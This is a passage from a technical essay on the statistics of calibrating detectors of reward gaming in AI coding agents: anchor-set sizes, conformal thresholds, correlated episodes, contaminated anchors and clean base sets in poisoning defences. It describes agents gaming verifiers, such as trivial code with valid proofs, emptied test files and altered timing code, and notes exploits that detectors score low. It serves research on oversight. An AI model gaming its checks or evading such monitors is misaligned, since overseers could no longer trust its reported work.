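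A proof that a program never crashes is valuable for security but is little evidence that the program does its job. An agent could submit a median function that always returns zero, along with a valid proof that it never crashes.

More ambitious specifications can leave gaps too. The blog kirancodes.me discusses a file-compression program with a Lean proof that decompressing a compressed file always restores the original, for any input under a gigabyte. The theorem doesn't require the compressed file to be smaller, so a compressor and decompressor that both returned their input unchanged would satisfy it.

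A proof also covers only the program, not the software it runs on. The blog's author had Claude test the compression program with more than 105 million runs, and Claude found a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the support code the program depends on.

The missing requirements are hard to write down because many are implicit. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports on an experiment with 21 known logic bugs, which break a rule about what the program should do. Claude Mythos 5 looked for them by attempting informal correctness proofs. It found eight when it had to infer the rules from the code and all 21 when the researchers supplied the rules.

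For anchors, someone who knows what the task was for should write the specification. The agent under examination should not write it, because it could choose something easy to prove.

### Why not use the stronger check as the reward?

If a check is good enough to certify anchors, developers could train the agent on it directly. The agent would then get no reward for the wrong work that the old verifier accepted, and developers would have less need for a gaming detector.

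If a stronger check takes little extra compute to run, as hidden tests do, it makes sense to include it in the reward. The check then becomes part of the verifier, and certifying anchors requires a different one.

Most of the stronger checks in this section are too expensive or too slow to run on every training episode. In *TestJack*, each audit is a long session in which a model repeatedly builds the software and runs tests. OpenAI needed at least six engineers per task to find the flaws in SWE-bench Verified. Even a small training run like that of Wong and colleagues produces about 100,000 episodes. A team might be able to check a few hundred of them this way, which could be enough to set a detector's threshold but not to train the agent.

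Even when a check is practical to run during training, there is also a reason to keep it out of the reward. If a check that now misses 10% of wrong work became the reward, it would reinforce the wrong work it misses, so the agent would produce more of that work and the miss rate would rise.

A compromise is to run the strong check on a sample and use the results to correct the reward, as Moya and colleagues did in their digit experiment. The agent then trains on those results, so the anchors should come from a separate sample not used in training.

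## How few clean episodes are enough

Fifty-nine clean episodes are enough to set a detector's threshold with 95% confidence that its false-alarm rate is at most 5%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 299 episodes. These numbers assume that the episodes are independent, which episodes from the same task usually are not.

### The smallest useful set

Suppose a team runs the detector on *n* clean episodes and sets the threshold at the highest score. None of these episodes sets off an alarm, but if their scores happened to be unusually low, the false-alarm rate over all clean episodes could still be large.

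The chance of this is easy to work out. Choose a limit *a*, such as 5%, and call the score that exactly 5% of all clean episodes exceed the 5% mark. The true rate is above 5% only if the threshold is below this mark, which means that every anchor scored below it. Each anchor does so with probability 1 − *a*, so the chance that all of them do is (1 − *a*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To keep that chance at or below *d*, the team needs

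*n* ≥ log *d* / log(1 − *a*).

The team can then be confident, at level 1 − *d*, that the true rate is no higher than *a*.

| Limit on the false-alarm rate | Anchors for 90% confidence | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

At 95% confidence, *n* is roughly 3/*a*. Raising the confidence level takes fairly few extra anchors, but a rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many.

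The number 59 is familiar in nuclear safety, where engineers can run only a limited number of accident simulations. According to *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (2017), the German nuclear safety institute GRS brought the formula behind it into the field in the early 1990s. The formula comes from work that the statistician Samuel Wilks published in 1941.

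The derivation doesn't depend on the shape of the score distribution or the quality of the detector. A detector that scored episodes at random would also need 59 anchors and get the same guarantee.

A team with fewer anchors has to accept a weaker guarantee or make stronger assumptions. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (Tong, Xia and colleagues, 2018) describes a lung cancer dataset with only 31 patients in the group that needed protection from misclassification. With 31 anchors, setting the threshold at the highest score limits the false-alarm rate to 9.2% at 95% confidence, or to 5% at 80% confidence. The paper avoids the minimum sample size by assuming that the data follow normal distributions, so that a threshold can be calculated from averages and spreads. This is risky for suspicion scores because the threshold depends on the few clean episodes with the highest scores, and a small sample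 provides little evidence of whether those follow a normal curve.

### Allowing some clean scores above the threshold

With more than the minimum number of anchors, the threshold can be lower than the highest score. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, give the general rule. Sort the *n* clean scores from lowest to highest and put the threshold at the *k*-th. The true rate exceeds *a* only if at least *k* of the anchors scored below the mark for *a*, and the probability of that is at most

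*v*(*k*) = Σ<sub>*j*=*k*</sub><sup>*n*</sup> C(*n*, *j*) (1 − *a*)<sup>*j*</sup> *a*<sup>*n*−*j*</sup>,

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* anchors out of *n*. The best choice is the smallest *k* for which *v*(*k*) is no more than *d*, because a lower threshold catches more gaming. If *k* = *n*, the sum has just one term, (1 − *a*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which gives the minimum sizes above.

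For 300 anchors and a 5% limit, the rule gives *k* = 292, so eight clean scores may lie above the threshold. The chance that the true rate exceeds 5% is then 3.4%. Allowing a ninth would raise that chance to 6.5%.

If the threshold is set so that 15 of the 300 clean scores (5%) are above it, the true rate exceeds 5% in about 57% of anchor sets. Tong and colleagues simulated 1,000 datasets, set each threshold so that at most 5% of the sample's clean scores were above it, and similarly found that only about half of the thresholds had a true rate below 5%. Cross-validation, which averages the error over several splits of the data, did no better.

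### A guarantee on average and a guarantee for one set

Some methods seem to need far fewer anchors. Conformal prediction, a family of methods that rank a new case among reference cases, gives each new episode a p-value. In the form that Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, use, it is

*p* = (1 + number of anchors scoring at least as high) / (*n* + 1).

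If three of 99 anchors score at least as high as the new episode, *p* is 4/100, or 0.04. The detector raises an alarm when *p* is at most *a*.

This works because a clean episode from the same source as the anchors is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. With 19 anchors, it has a 1 in 20 chance of scoring highest, which would give it a *p* of 0.05. So 19 anchors are enough for a 5% false-alarm rate, and 99 for a 1% rate. With fewer, *p* can't get low enough to raise an alarm.

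The 1 in 20 false-alarm rate is an average over possible anchor sets as well as new episodes. If 1,000 teams each collected 19 anchors and used the highest score as their threshold, their false-alarm rates would average 5%, but about 377 of the teams would have a true rate above 5%, and about 135 would have one above 10%. A team can't tell from its anchors whether its own rate is high. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) point out in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that a researcher who has paid for one expensive clean dataset gets little reassurance from how other researchers' datasets would perform on average.

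The table compares the two guarantees and converts the rates into alarms per 100,000 clean episodes, about the size of the training run described at the start.

| Intended rate | Alarms per 100,000 | Anchors needed on average | Chance that the true rate is higher | Anchors needed for 95% confidence | Average alarms with the larger set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,000 | 19 | 38% | 59 | 1,667 |
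| 1% | 1,000 | 99 | 37% | 299 | 333 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 999 | 37% | 2,995 | 33 |

To be fairly sure of staying under 5,000 false alarms, a team with 59 anchors has to set a threshold that produces only about 1,700 on average (last column). That threshold will miss some gaming that a lower one would have caught.

Going from 19 anchors to 100 doesn't solve the problem if the team keeps using the average guarantee. In *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025) considered a case with 100 calibration points and a target error rate of 10%. Nearly half of the calibration sets gave a true error rate above 10%, and about one in ten gave a rate above 14%. The researchers recommend choosing in advance the highest acceptable error rate and the desired confidence of staying within it, which amounts to the rule of Tong, Feng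 and Li.

The guarantee a team needs depends on how it uses the alarms. If it draws new anchors many times during a project, lucky and unlucky draws should roughly cancel out, so a guarantee that holds on average may be enough. This averaging doesn't happen if the team uses one set for a whole training run.

The lower bound on gaming given earlier, (*F* − *a*)/(1 − *a*), where *F* is the share of episodes flagged, also calls for the high-confidence guarantee. Suppose the detector flags 10% of current episodes and the team believes the false-alarm rate *a* is 5%. The lower bound is then 5.3% of episodes. But if the 5% came from 19 anchors, there is a 14% chance that the true false-alarm rate is above 10%, in which case there may be no gaming.

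Combining the p-values of a whole batch to test whether it contains any gaming can also go wrong. Fisher's method, a standard way to combine them, assumes that the p-values are independent, but these all depend on the same anchors. Bates and colleagues showed that in large samples with three times as many judged episodes as anchors, a test meant to have a 5% false alarm rate has a rate of 20.5%. The rate approaches 50% as the ratio of judged episodes to anchors grows. They also give a corrected version of the test.

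A low false-alarm rate matters most early in training, when gaming is rare. In Wong and colleagues' coding environment, 0.09% of episodes were gaming before training. At that rate, a detector that catches 80% of gaming episodes would raise 72 correct alarms in 100,000 episodes. With a 5% false-alarm rate, it would also raise about 5,000 false ones, so only 1.4% of alarms would be real. With a 0.1% false-alarm rate, about 42% would be real, if the detector could still catch 80% of gaming episodes at the higher threshold. Anyone who plans to investigate every alarm therefore has good reason to want thousands of verified-clean episodes. Far fewer are enough to notice gaming becoming common.

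### What more anchors buy

With 59 anchors, a single odd episode can make the threshold too high to be useful. Suppose one clean episode in 200 scores higher than almost all gaming, perhaps because its task required changing a test. A set of 59 has a 26% chance of containing at least one such episode. If it does, the threshold rises to that episode's score, and the detector catches almost nothing. The false-alarm guarantee still holds, because the detector almost never raises an alarm.

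A set of 300 will probably contain one or two of these episodes, but they hardly matter, because the rule allows eight clean scores above the threshold. The chance that the set contains nine or more of these episodes is below 1 in 10,000.

Even without odd episodes, the highest of 59 scores is usually well above the 5% mark. Hallee and Metzroth (2017) tested the formula on a standard normal distribution, where the mark is at 1.645. The highest of 59 values gave an estimate of 2.31, the second-highest of 93 gave 2.12, and the third-highest of 124 gave 2.03. All three choices limit the rate to 5% with 95% confidence.

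Suppose clean scores follow this distribution and gaming scores follow the same distribution shifted up by 2, as in a simulation by Tong, Feng and Li.

| Anchors | Clean scores allowed above the threshold | Typical threshold | Gaming caught at that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 2.31 | 38% |
| 93 | 1 | 2.12 | 45% |
| 124 | 2 | 2.03 | 49% |
| 300 | 8 | 1.90 | 54% |
| 1,000 | 38 | 1.77 | 59% |
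| Unlimited | 5% of them | 1.645 | 64% |

Going from 59 anchors to 300 adds 16 percentage points to the detection rate, and the next 700 add only about five. For a 5% limit, a few hundred independent anchors seem a sensible target.

Adding anchors can lower the detection rate if the new total falls between two rows. For any set of 59 to 92 anchors, the threshold has to be the highest score, according to the documentation of OpenTURNS, a statistics library. The highest of 92 scores tends to be higher than the highest of 59, so a team that goes from 59 anchors to 92 lowers its detection rate in this example from 38% to 32%. A 93rd anchor raises it to 45%. *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (2026) describes these jumps as a major limitation of Wilks's method, because they make limits more extreme than necessary. A team with 80 anchors would do better to discard 21 at random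 before looking at any scores, or to collect 13 more.

A lower target false-alarm rate requires more clean episodes for the same relative precision. Bates and colleagues show that the spread of the true false-alarm rate, relative to its target, shrinks in proportion to 1/√(*na*), where *n* is the number of clean episodes and *a* is the target rate. A 1% target therefore needs five times as many clean episodes as a 5% target, and halving the relative spread at a given target takes four times as many.

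### Episodes that share a task

These numbers are all for independent episodes. An agent's ten attempts at one task are not independent, because whatever makes one honest attempt look suspicious is likely to affect the others. If a task requires changes to the test file, all ten attempts may get high scores. Those ten alone would exceed the eight episodes allowed above the threshold in a set of 300.

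Missing a kind of task altogether is more dangerous. Suppose that the detector always gives a high score to honest work on 6% of tasks. A random choice of 30 tasks has about a 16% chance of including none of these, however many times the agent attempts each one. In that case the team would set its threshold too low, and the true false-alarm rate would be at least 6%. A set of 300 episodes from 300 different tasks would almost certainly include some of these tasks.

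Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, which shows how much grouping increases the variance of an average. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the formula as

design effect = 1 + ρ(*m* − 1),

where *m* is the number of members in each group and ρ is the correlation between members of the same group. Dividing the number of episodes by the design effect gives the number of independent episodes that would be equally informative.

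If 300 episodes come from 30 families of ten, and episodes within a family have a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 0.3 × 9 = 3.7, so the set is equivalent to about 81 independent episodes. That is still enough for a 5% limit, but only if no clean scores are above the threshold, whereas 300 independent episodes would allow eight. A 1% limit needs about 300 independent episodes, and with 81 the confidence in it is only 56%.

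The correlation may well be higher than 0.3. Most values in education research are between 0 and 0.2, but *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) reports much higher ones for AI agents run up to 64 times on each question. On GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require reasoning and tools, the correlation ranged from 0.30 to 0.77, depending on the model and the difficulty. On FRAMES, which requires combining facts from several documents, it ranged from 0.50 to 0.71. These figures are for whether the agent's answers were correct, and the correlation for suspicion scores could be different. But if it were above about 0.45, the 300 episodes would be equivalent to fewer than 59 independent ones, too few for even a 5% limit at 95% confidence.

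| Arrangement of 300 episodes | Worth at ρ = 0.3 | Worth at ρ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 families of one | 300 | 300 |
| 150 families of two | 231 | 176 |
| 30 families of ten | 81 | 41 |
| 10 families of thirty | 31 | 14 |

Adding more attempts from the same families soon stops helping. With 30 families and a correlation of 0.3 within families, no number of attempts can provide more information than 30/0.3, or 100, independent episodes. Mustahsan and colleagues similarly recommend using as many tasks as possible, with fewer runs of each, when measuring an agent's accuracy on a fixed budget. In their example, 100 tasks with four runs each had a standard error 68% lower than ten tasks with 40 runs each.

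This is easy to overlook when the anchors come from a training log. Wong and colleagues' runs use 16 attempts per problem, so a step of 256 episodes covers only 16 problems. Even if every episode in that step were clean, a correlation of 0.3 between attempts at the same problem would leave them with only as much information as about 47 independent episodes.

The correction is only approximate because the design effect is a formula for averages, and here it is applied to the few highest scores. It depends on how often episodes exceed the threshold together, which is hard to estimate when few clean episodes exceed it at all. The usual statistical approximations are also unreliable for small samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) reports that standard confidence intervals fail for small sets of clustered questions.

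A safer option is to take one episode at random from each family. This gives 30 independent anchors, enough for a 5% rate on average, but the team can be only 79% confident that its own set stays under 5%. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (2023) develops a version of conformal prediction that uses every episode and still gives a valid guarantee on average for new groups. This version is overly cautious when there are few groups, according to *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026), and no method can make up for having too few tasks.

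### What has to be true

The guarantees also require that nobody used the anchors to build the detector. A detector tends to give lower suspicion scores to the clean episodes it was fitted to than to new ones, so a threshold based on those scores would be too low. Tong, Feng and Li split the clean data in half, fit the detector on one half and set the threshold on the other. With an even split, an anomaly detector that learns from clean episodes would therefore need 118 of them. Tuning a judge model's prompt until it stops flagging the anchors also counts as fitting.

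The team has to choose the rate and confidence before looking at the anchors' scores. If it tries several thresholds and keeps the one it likes best, the calculation for a single threshold no longer applies. Bates and colleagues give adjusted p-values that remain valid for all thresholds at once. In one of their examples, with 1,000 anchors and 90% confidence, the adjustment raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038.

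A judge model may also give many episodes exactly the same score. The guarantee still holds if the detector raises an alarm only for scores strictly above the threshold, but if one of 59 anchors gets the maximum score, the detector can never raise an alarm. Bashari and colleagues suggest breaking ties by adding a little random noise, though this can't recover a distinction the judge didn't make.

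Two other assumptions are harder to satisfy. The anchors must come from the same distribution as the clean episodes the detector will evaluate, and they must all be clean. A little undetected gaming among the anchors usually makes the detector miss more gaming rather than raise more false alarms.

### Why the detection rate needs gaming examples

A clean set can't measure the detection rate, however many anchors it has. The 64% at the bottom of the detection table depends on the assumption that gaming scores are shifted up by 2. With a shift of 1, the detection rate would be 26%, but the anchors' scores would be the same.

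The AUC doesn't determine the detection rate either. The two curves in that example have an AUC of 0.92. Bercovich and colleagues measured the same AUC in their test without the agent's commentary, where the detection rate was only 44%. AUC averages over all possible thresholds, most of which would produce far more false alarms than anyone would accept.

The gaming examples used to measure the detection rate, like the anchors, must be separate from those used to fit the detector. Small samples of gaming are as uninformative as small samples of clean episodes. In Kezendirane's order-reconciliation study, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite caught 9 of 14 exploit attempts, or 64% (95% confidence interval 39% to 84%), and flagged one of 35 honest failures (95% confidence interval 1% to 15%). If it had caught 64 of 100 attempts, the interval for the detection rate would have narrowed to roughly 54% to 73%,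 assuming the attempts were independent.

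## How much undetected gaming an anchor set can tolerate

Suppose 18 of 300 anchors actually contain gaming. That is 6%, the error rate METR expects among MALT's unread transcripts. Suppose also that the detector scores all 18 above every clean anchor.

With conformal p-values, the detector raises an alarm at the 5% level only if at most 14 anchors score as high as the new episode, since (1 + 14)/301 is just under 0.05. A new gaming episode of the same kind as the 18 gaming anchors is equally likely to take any of the 19 places when ranked with them. The detector flags it if it ranks in the top 15, so it catches 15/19 of such episodes, or 79%. At the 1% level, at most two anchors may score as high, and the detector catches only 3/19, or 16%. With a clean anchor set, it would catch all of them at either level.

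The table shows the share of new gaming that the detector catches at other levels of contamination. The 95% confidence columns use the rule from the previous section, which leaves eight of the 300 scores above the threshold for a 5% limit and none for a 1% limit.

| Gaming among 300 anchors | 5% on average | 5% with 95% confidence | 1% on average | 1% with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (1%) | 100% | 100% | 75% | 25% |
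| 9 (3%) | 100% | 90% | 30% | 10% |
| 18 (6%) | 79% | 47% | 16% | 5% |
| 30 (10%) | 48% | 29% | 10% | 3% |

As a rough rule, the contamination has to be below the team's target false-alarm rate, and well below it if the team wants the high-confidence guarantee. Collecting more anchors of the same quality doesn't help. With 180 gaming episodes among 3,000 anchors, the detector catches 83% at the 5% level and 17% at the 1% level, almost the same as before.

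As in the HACKTRACE example of contaminated anchors, the true false-alarm rate is close to zero, and this can't be determined from the anchors' scores. The lower bound on gaming, (*F* − *a*)/(1 − *a*), still holds because it assumes more false alarms than really occur, but it is weaker than the bound from a pure set.

### The contamination lemma

Bashari and colleagues proved a general version of this. Let *n*<sub>0</sub> be the number of clean anchors, *n*<sub>1</sub> the number of gaming anchors and *a* the intended false-alarm rate. Let *L* be the share of the gaming anchors that score at or below the threshold, on average. Then

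false-alarm rate ≤ *a* − [*n*<sub>1</sub>/(*n*<sub>0</sub> + 1)] × (1 − *a* − *L*).

Contamination lowers the false-alarm rate if gaming anchors score above the threshold more often than the intended rate *a*. If they score above it less often, the false-alarm rate can rise above *a*.

In the proof, a new clean episode joins the ranking of *n* anchors, and at most *a*(*n* + 1) of the *n* + 1 episodes can lie above the threshold. Gaming anchors take up some of those places. The new episode is equally likely to take any of the *n*<sub>0</sub> + 1 clean positions, so its chance of raising an alarm is at most the number of remaining places divided by *n*<sub>0</sub> + 1. In the example, 14 of the 18 gaming anchors are above the threshold at the 5% level, which leaves about one place for 283 clean episodes, so the lemma limits the false-alarm rate to 0.4%.

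Now suppose the 18 gaming anchors score below every clean one. Then *L* is 1, and the limit rises from 5% to *a*(*n* + 1)/(*n*<sub>0</sub> + 1), or 5.3%. The chance that the true rate exceeds 5% also rises, from 3.4% to 5.5%, which slightly weakens the high-confidence guarantee. So low-scoring gaming can increase false alarms, but not by much at these levels of contamination.

*When Does Trimming Help Conformal Prediction?* (Wang, 2026) simulated heavier contamination, in which 20% of the reference points came from another source and had unusually low scores. The target was for 10% of clean points to score above the threshold, but an average of 12.9% did.

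Bashari and colleagues expect the cautious case to be more common in practice, because a reasonably accurate detector gives outliers high scores unless someone has designed them to look normal. That seems fair for ordinary outliers, but it is less certain for gaming, because training that penalises alarms could favour exploits that the detector scores low.

### Deleting the highest scores, with and without checking them

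If gaming tends to score high, deleting the highest-scoring anchors without looking at them can remove some of it, but can also remove the high-scoring clean episodes that determine the threshold. If a team deletes the top 18 scores from 300 anchors that were all clean, the false-alarm rate rises to 10.6% at the 5% level and to 6.6% at the 1% level.

Bashari and colleagues propose an alternative, Label-Trim, which uses a small labelling budget to check the highest-scoring anchors and deletes only those that turn out to be gaming. They tested both remedies on nine outlier-detection datasets. Three were tables of measurements or transactions, with 2,500 reference points each. The other six used CIFAR-10 photographs (a standard collection of small images in ten classes) as clean examples and images from other collections as outliers, with 3,000 images in each reference set.

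The averages below are for the six image datasets, with an intended false-alarm rate of 1%. Detection is relative to what it was with the contaminated set left unchanged.

| Reference set | False alarms, 3% contamination | Detection | False alarms, 5% contamination | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 0.5% | 1.00 | 0.4% | 1.00 |
| Highest scores deleted unseen | 2.7% | 2.79 | 3.6% | 4.16 |
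| 50 highest scores checked | 1.0% | 1.52 | 0.8% | 1.79 |
| Perfectly clean | 1.0% | 1.55 | 0.9% | 1.96 |

Deleting suspected outliers without checking them gives the highest detection rate, but only because it lowers the threshold too far. It fails even though the method used the true number of outliers, which a real team wouldn't know. Checking 50 images, less than 2% of the set, recovers nearly all the lost detection at 3% contamination. At 5% there are 150 outliers, so 50 checks can't remove them all, and the threshold stays somewhat too high.

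These are relative gains on a hard task. When the outliers were texture images and contamination was 3%, the checks raised the detection rate from 15.9% to 23.0%.

Bashari and colleagues also used the same 50 labels on a random sample and kept only the clean images in it. At the 1% level this caught nothing, because a p-value of 0.01 needs at least 99 anchors and 50 labels can't supply that many. At the 2% level, with 3% contamination, it caught 39% less than the uncleaned set, while checking the highest scores caught 23% more. A team with a large, mostly clean pool and few labels may therefore do better to check the highest-scoring episodes in the pool and remove the contaminated ones than to build a very small set of verified-clean episodes.

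The labeller checks only high scores, so clean anchors and new clean episodes no longer get quite the same treatment, which can push the false-alarm rate above *a*. A second theorem shows that the excess is at most 1/(*n*<sub>0</sub> + 1) on average if the number of checks is at most *a*(*n* + 1) and the remaining gaming episodes score high.

For 300 anchors and a 5% false-alarm rate, the theorem covers 15 checks. In the opening example, those checks would remove 15 of the 18 gaming anchors, and the detector would then catch all new gaming of that kind at the 5% level and 89% (17/19) at the 1% level. The theorem covers only three checks at 1%, so 15 exceeds its limit. The image experiments also exceeded the limit, using 50 checks instead of 30, but their average false-alarm rate stayed at about 1% or below.

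Deleting unseen can work when the score used for deletion is separate from the score that sets the alarm. If *c* is the contamination before deletion, and the deletion rule keeps a share *k*<sub>0</sub> of the clean anchors and *k*<sub>1</sub> of the gaming ones, the contamination afterwards is

*ck*<sub>1</sub> / [(1 − *c*)*k*<sub>0</sub> + *ck*<sub>1</sub>].

If the rule keeps clean and contaminating points equally often, the proportion of contamination doesn't change. On US census data, with Californians as the clean group and people from other states as the contamination, three standard outlier scores kept both groups at nearly the same rate, and deletion changed the average results by at most 0.05 percentage points. By contrast, in Wang's simulation a separate score distinguished the foreign points almost perfectly, and deleting them lowered the 12.9% to 10.5%.

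### Gaming that never gets checked

Checking only the highest-scoring episodes misses any gaming that the detector scores low. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 malicious examples, written to look like ordinary training data, into 5,040 benign ones from a mathematics dataset. Three text anomaly detectors then each flagged the most unusual 2%. Even the best detector missed most of the malicious examples, so checking only the flagged ones would have left most of the contamination in place.

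Low-scoring gaming among the anchors barely moves the threshold, but it is evidence that the detector will miss the same exploit at any sensible threshold. It does more harm if the team later trains a detector on the anchors, as the mislabelled episodes with emptied test files did in HACKTRACE. A better detector might also score the same exploit high, and the old anchors would then set its threshold too high.

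The way to find such gaming is to re-check anchors at random, ignoring their scores. The formula that gave 59 as the smallest anchor set works here too. If *k* random checks all come back clean, it gives a 95% upper bound on the contamination *c*:

*c* ≤ 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*k*</sup>, or roughly 3/*k*.

If 59 re-checks all come back clean, they put an upper bound of 5% on the contamination, and about 300 clean re-checks lower the bound to 1%. If one re-check finds gaming, the team needs 93 in total for the 5% bound, and if two do, it needs 124. The bound is slightly conservative for a small set, because no anchor is checked twice. In the opening example, 59 random checks would miss all 18 gaming anchors about 2% of the time.

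The formula assumes that a re-check always detects gaming. If it detects only half of it, the bound doubles to about 6/*k*. A re-check that only repeats the check that admitted the anchor may detect almost none, so re-checks need better evidence than the original check used.

Random checks measure how much gaming is left in the anchor set, but they can't replace checks of the highest scores, which repair the threshold. Suppose nine of the 18 gaming anchors score above all the clean ones and the other nine look like typical clean episodes. Checking the top 15 scores would find all nine high-scoring ones and probably none of the others. Fifty-nine random checks would find three or four of the 18, enough to show that the set is contaminated, but would leave about seven of the high-scoring ones in it. The detector would then still catch only about a quarter of new high-scoring gaming at the 1%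 level.

The team should draw the random sample from the whole set before deleting anything, or draw a new one afterwards. Including the targeted checks in the random count would bias the estimate. Wang similarly concludes that, for reference data in general, contaminated data alone usually can't show how a threshold will perform on clean cases, so a numerical guarantee needs an independent audit.

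### Clean base sets in data poisoning

Research on data poisoning has dealt with the same problem for longer. In a poisoning attack, an attacker plants examples in a model's training data to control its behaviour. The attacker often does this through a backdoor, which is a hidden pattern that makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer. Many defences compare the suspect data or model with a small "base set" of examples known to be clean.

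In 2022, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *META-SIFT*, tested what happens when that set is not quite clean. They put poisoned or mislabelled images into the base sets of five well-known defences:

| Defence | Bad images in the base set | Result with a clean base set | Result with the bad images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector, finds poisoned images | 1 of 100 | catches 99.95% | catches 3.1% |
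| MNTD, finds backdoored models | 10 of 1,000 | AUC 0.999 | AUC 0.628 |
| I-BAU, removes backdoors | 8 of 1,000 | attack succeeds 12.6% of the time | 81.8% |
| Neural Cleanse, removes backdoors | 30 of 1,000 | attack succeeds 18.8% of the time | 62.7% |
| MW-Net, trains despite wrong labels | 20 of 100 | accuracy 91.2% | accuracy 81.8% |

The frequency detector did far worse than guessing after a single bad image. This drop is much more abrupt than the loss in the opening example, probably because most of these defences learn from the base set. MNTD trains hundreds of small models on it, and both backdoor removers use it to retrain the suspect model. A threshold depends only on how the anchors rank, so one bad anchor in 300 can move it by at most one place. An anomaly detector fitted to the anchors is more like the poisoning defences, so its anchors probably need to be purer.

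Some defences are less fragile. *CLIBE* (2024) replaced 20% of the reference texts used by its detector of language-model backdoors with texts containing the attacker's trigger, and found the detector generally insensitive to the change.

Zeng and colleagues' findings on size are more encouraging. They found that a base set smaller than 1% of the training data is enough for effective defences, if it is pure. One exception, cited in *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026), is De-Pois, which by default uses a base set as large as 20% of the training data. Its accuracy falls from about 0.9 to 0.7 as that share shrinks towards 0.5%.

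Zeng and colleagues then tried to pick a clean base set out of poisoned data. They used five automated methods to score CIFAR-10 images for unusualness and kept the 1,000 least unusual. Every method did worse than random selection against at least one of four kinds of attack. One method ranked images by their distance from a typical example of their class, which it reconstructed from a model trained on the poisoned data. For one attack, all 100 images it picked from the targeted class were poisoned. Choosing anchors because a detector gives them low scores carries the same risk, especially if the detector was trained on contaminated episodes.

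To test human inspection, the researchers hired 48 inspectors from three data-labelling companies and gave each of them 1,000 images, 100 of which were poisoned. The inspectors missed about 8% of the poisoned images when the attacker had changed only the label, and 11% when the attacker had changed both image and label. When the attacker had changed only the image, they missed more than 86%, close to what random guessing would miss. They also rejected about 9% of the clean images. At those rates, inspection would reduce the poisoned share from 10% to about 1.3% for attacks on both image and label, but only to 9.5% for attacks on the image alone. Both shares are higher than the 0.8% that defeated I-BAU.

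The comparison with gaming is imperfect because these attackers designed tiny changes to small pictures so that people wouldn't notice them. A transcript usually contains some trace of an exploit, and the model may have had no reason to hide it.

Their own method, Meta-Sift, did much better. It assumes that poisoned examples follow different patterns from clean ones, so it looks for a way to split the data so that a model trained on one part performs badly on the other. It then keeps the examples that belong most clearly to the larger, consistent part. Against each of 12 attacks on CIFAR-10, all 1,000 images it selected were clean. In one test, the frequency detector caught 88.5% of poisoned images when it used Meta-Sift's selection as the base set, 89.3% with a truly clean set, and 44.9% with a random selection.

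Meta-Sift assumes that poisoned examples are a minority. That would be a poor assumption late in a training run like Wong and colleagues', where 79% of episodes were gaming. The gaming episodes would then be the largest consistent group, and the method might well return them as clean.

Pal, Yao and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* that finding some clean images, as Meta-Sift does, is much easier than finding all the poisoned ones in a dataset with 45,000 clean images and 5,000 poisoned ones. In their test, Meta-Sift was accurate when it had to pick a small share of the clean images but less accurate when it had to pick 80% or more. Finding some clean episodes is often enough for an anchor set, which needs only a few hundred. But keeping only the episodes that look most certainly clean removes the odd-looking honest work that the threshold depends on, as does deleting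 the highest scores without inspecting the episodes.

Newer detectors still rely on trusted examples. *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses 30 clean images per class and reports catching more than 99.5% of poisoned images with under 2% false alarms, averaged over the attacks on each of three datasets. It sets the threshold from the average and spread of the clean scores, so a single bad reference can distort it. If one of the 30 scored ten standard deviations above the average of the rest, the threshold would rise from about 2.5 to about 5.5 standard deviations above that average. *Phantom Transfer* (2026), which studies poisoned fine-tuning data in language models, reports that mixing in clean data can weaken the attack, but only if the defender has enough trusted data.

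Han and colleagues question whether the base set should contain only clean examples. Anyone who inspects examples carefully enough to certify the clean ones will also find some poisoned ones, which most defences throw away. Their defence, SAGE, keeps both, with their labels. It compares each new image with all the verified ones and averages their labels, giving more weight to the most similar images. In tests on CIFAR-10 with three attacks that use no trigger, SAGE found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images while discarding less than 2% of the training data. Even a handful of verified poisoned examples helped substantially.

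Gamed episodes that a team finds while checking its anchors are worth keeping for the same reason. Those found in random re-checks are particularly useful because they can include exploits that the detector scores too low to flag.

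## Whether the anchors resemble the episodes being judged

An anchor set with no gaming can still give the wrong threshold, because other clean episodes may not score the way the anchors do. The usual ways of certifying episodes make this likely. A reviewer can check a ten-line bug fix in a few minutes, and a familiar task often comes with a reference solution. A long project in an unfamiliar code base takes longer to check and has no reference solution, so certified episodes tend to be short, simple and familiar.

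Gaming is more worrying in the episodes left out of the anchor set. Training reinforces exploits most strongly on hard problems, where honest attempts rarely earn much reward. Long episodes also give the agent more chances to find an exploit and make it easier for the reviewer to miss.

The mismatch can cause false alarms on honest but unusual work. On a long task, an agent might write its own test scripts, kill a stuck process or change the system clock to reproduce a bug. A detector calibrated on ten-line fixes, where none of that happens, may flag all of it.

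The other result is a missed detection. If an agent works honestly for 300 steps and then alters one line of timing code, the score may stay below the threshold because most of the transcript is ordinary work.

Counting how many clean episodes from long tasks the detector flags shows how often it raises false alarms on those tasks. These episodes help with missed reward gaming only when the detector scores all long episodes low, including honest ones. Developers can then lower the threshold for long episodes.

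### Four restricted trusted sets

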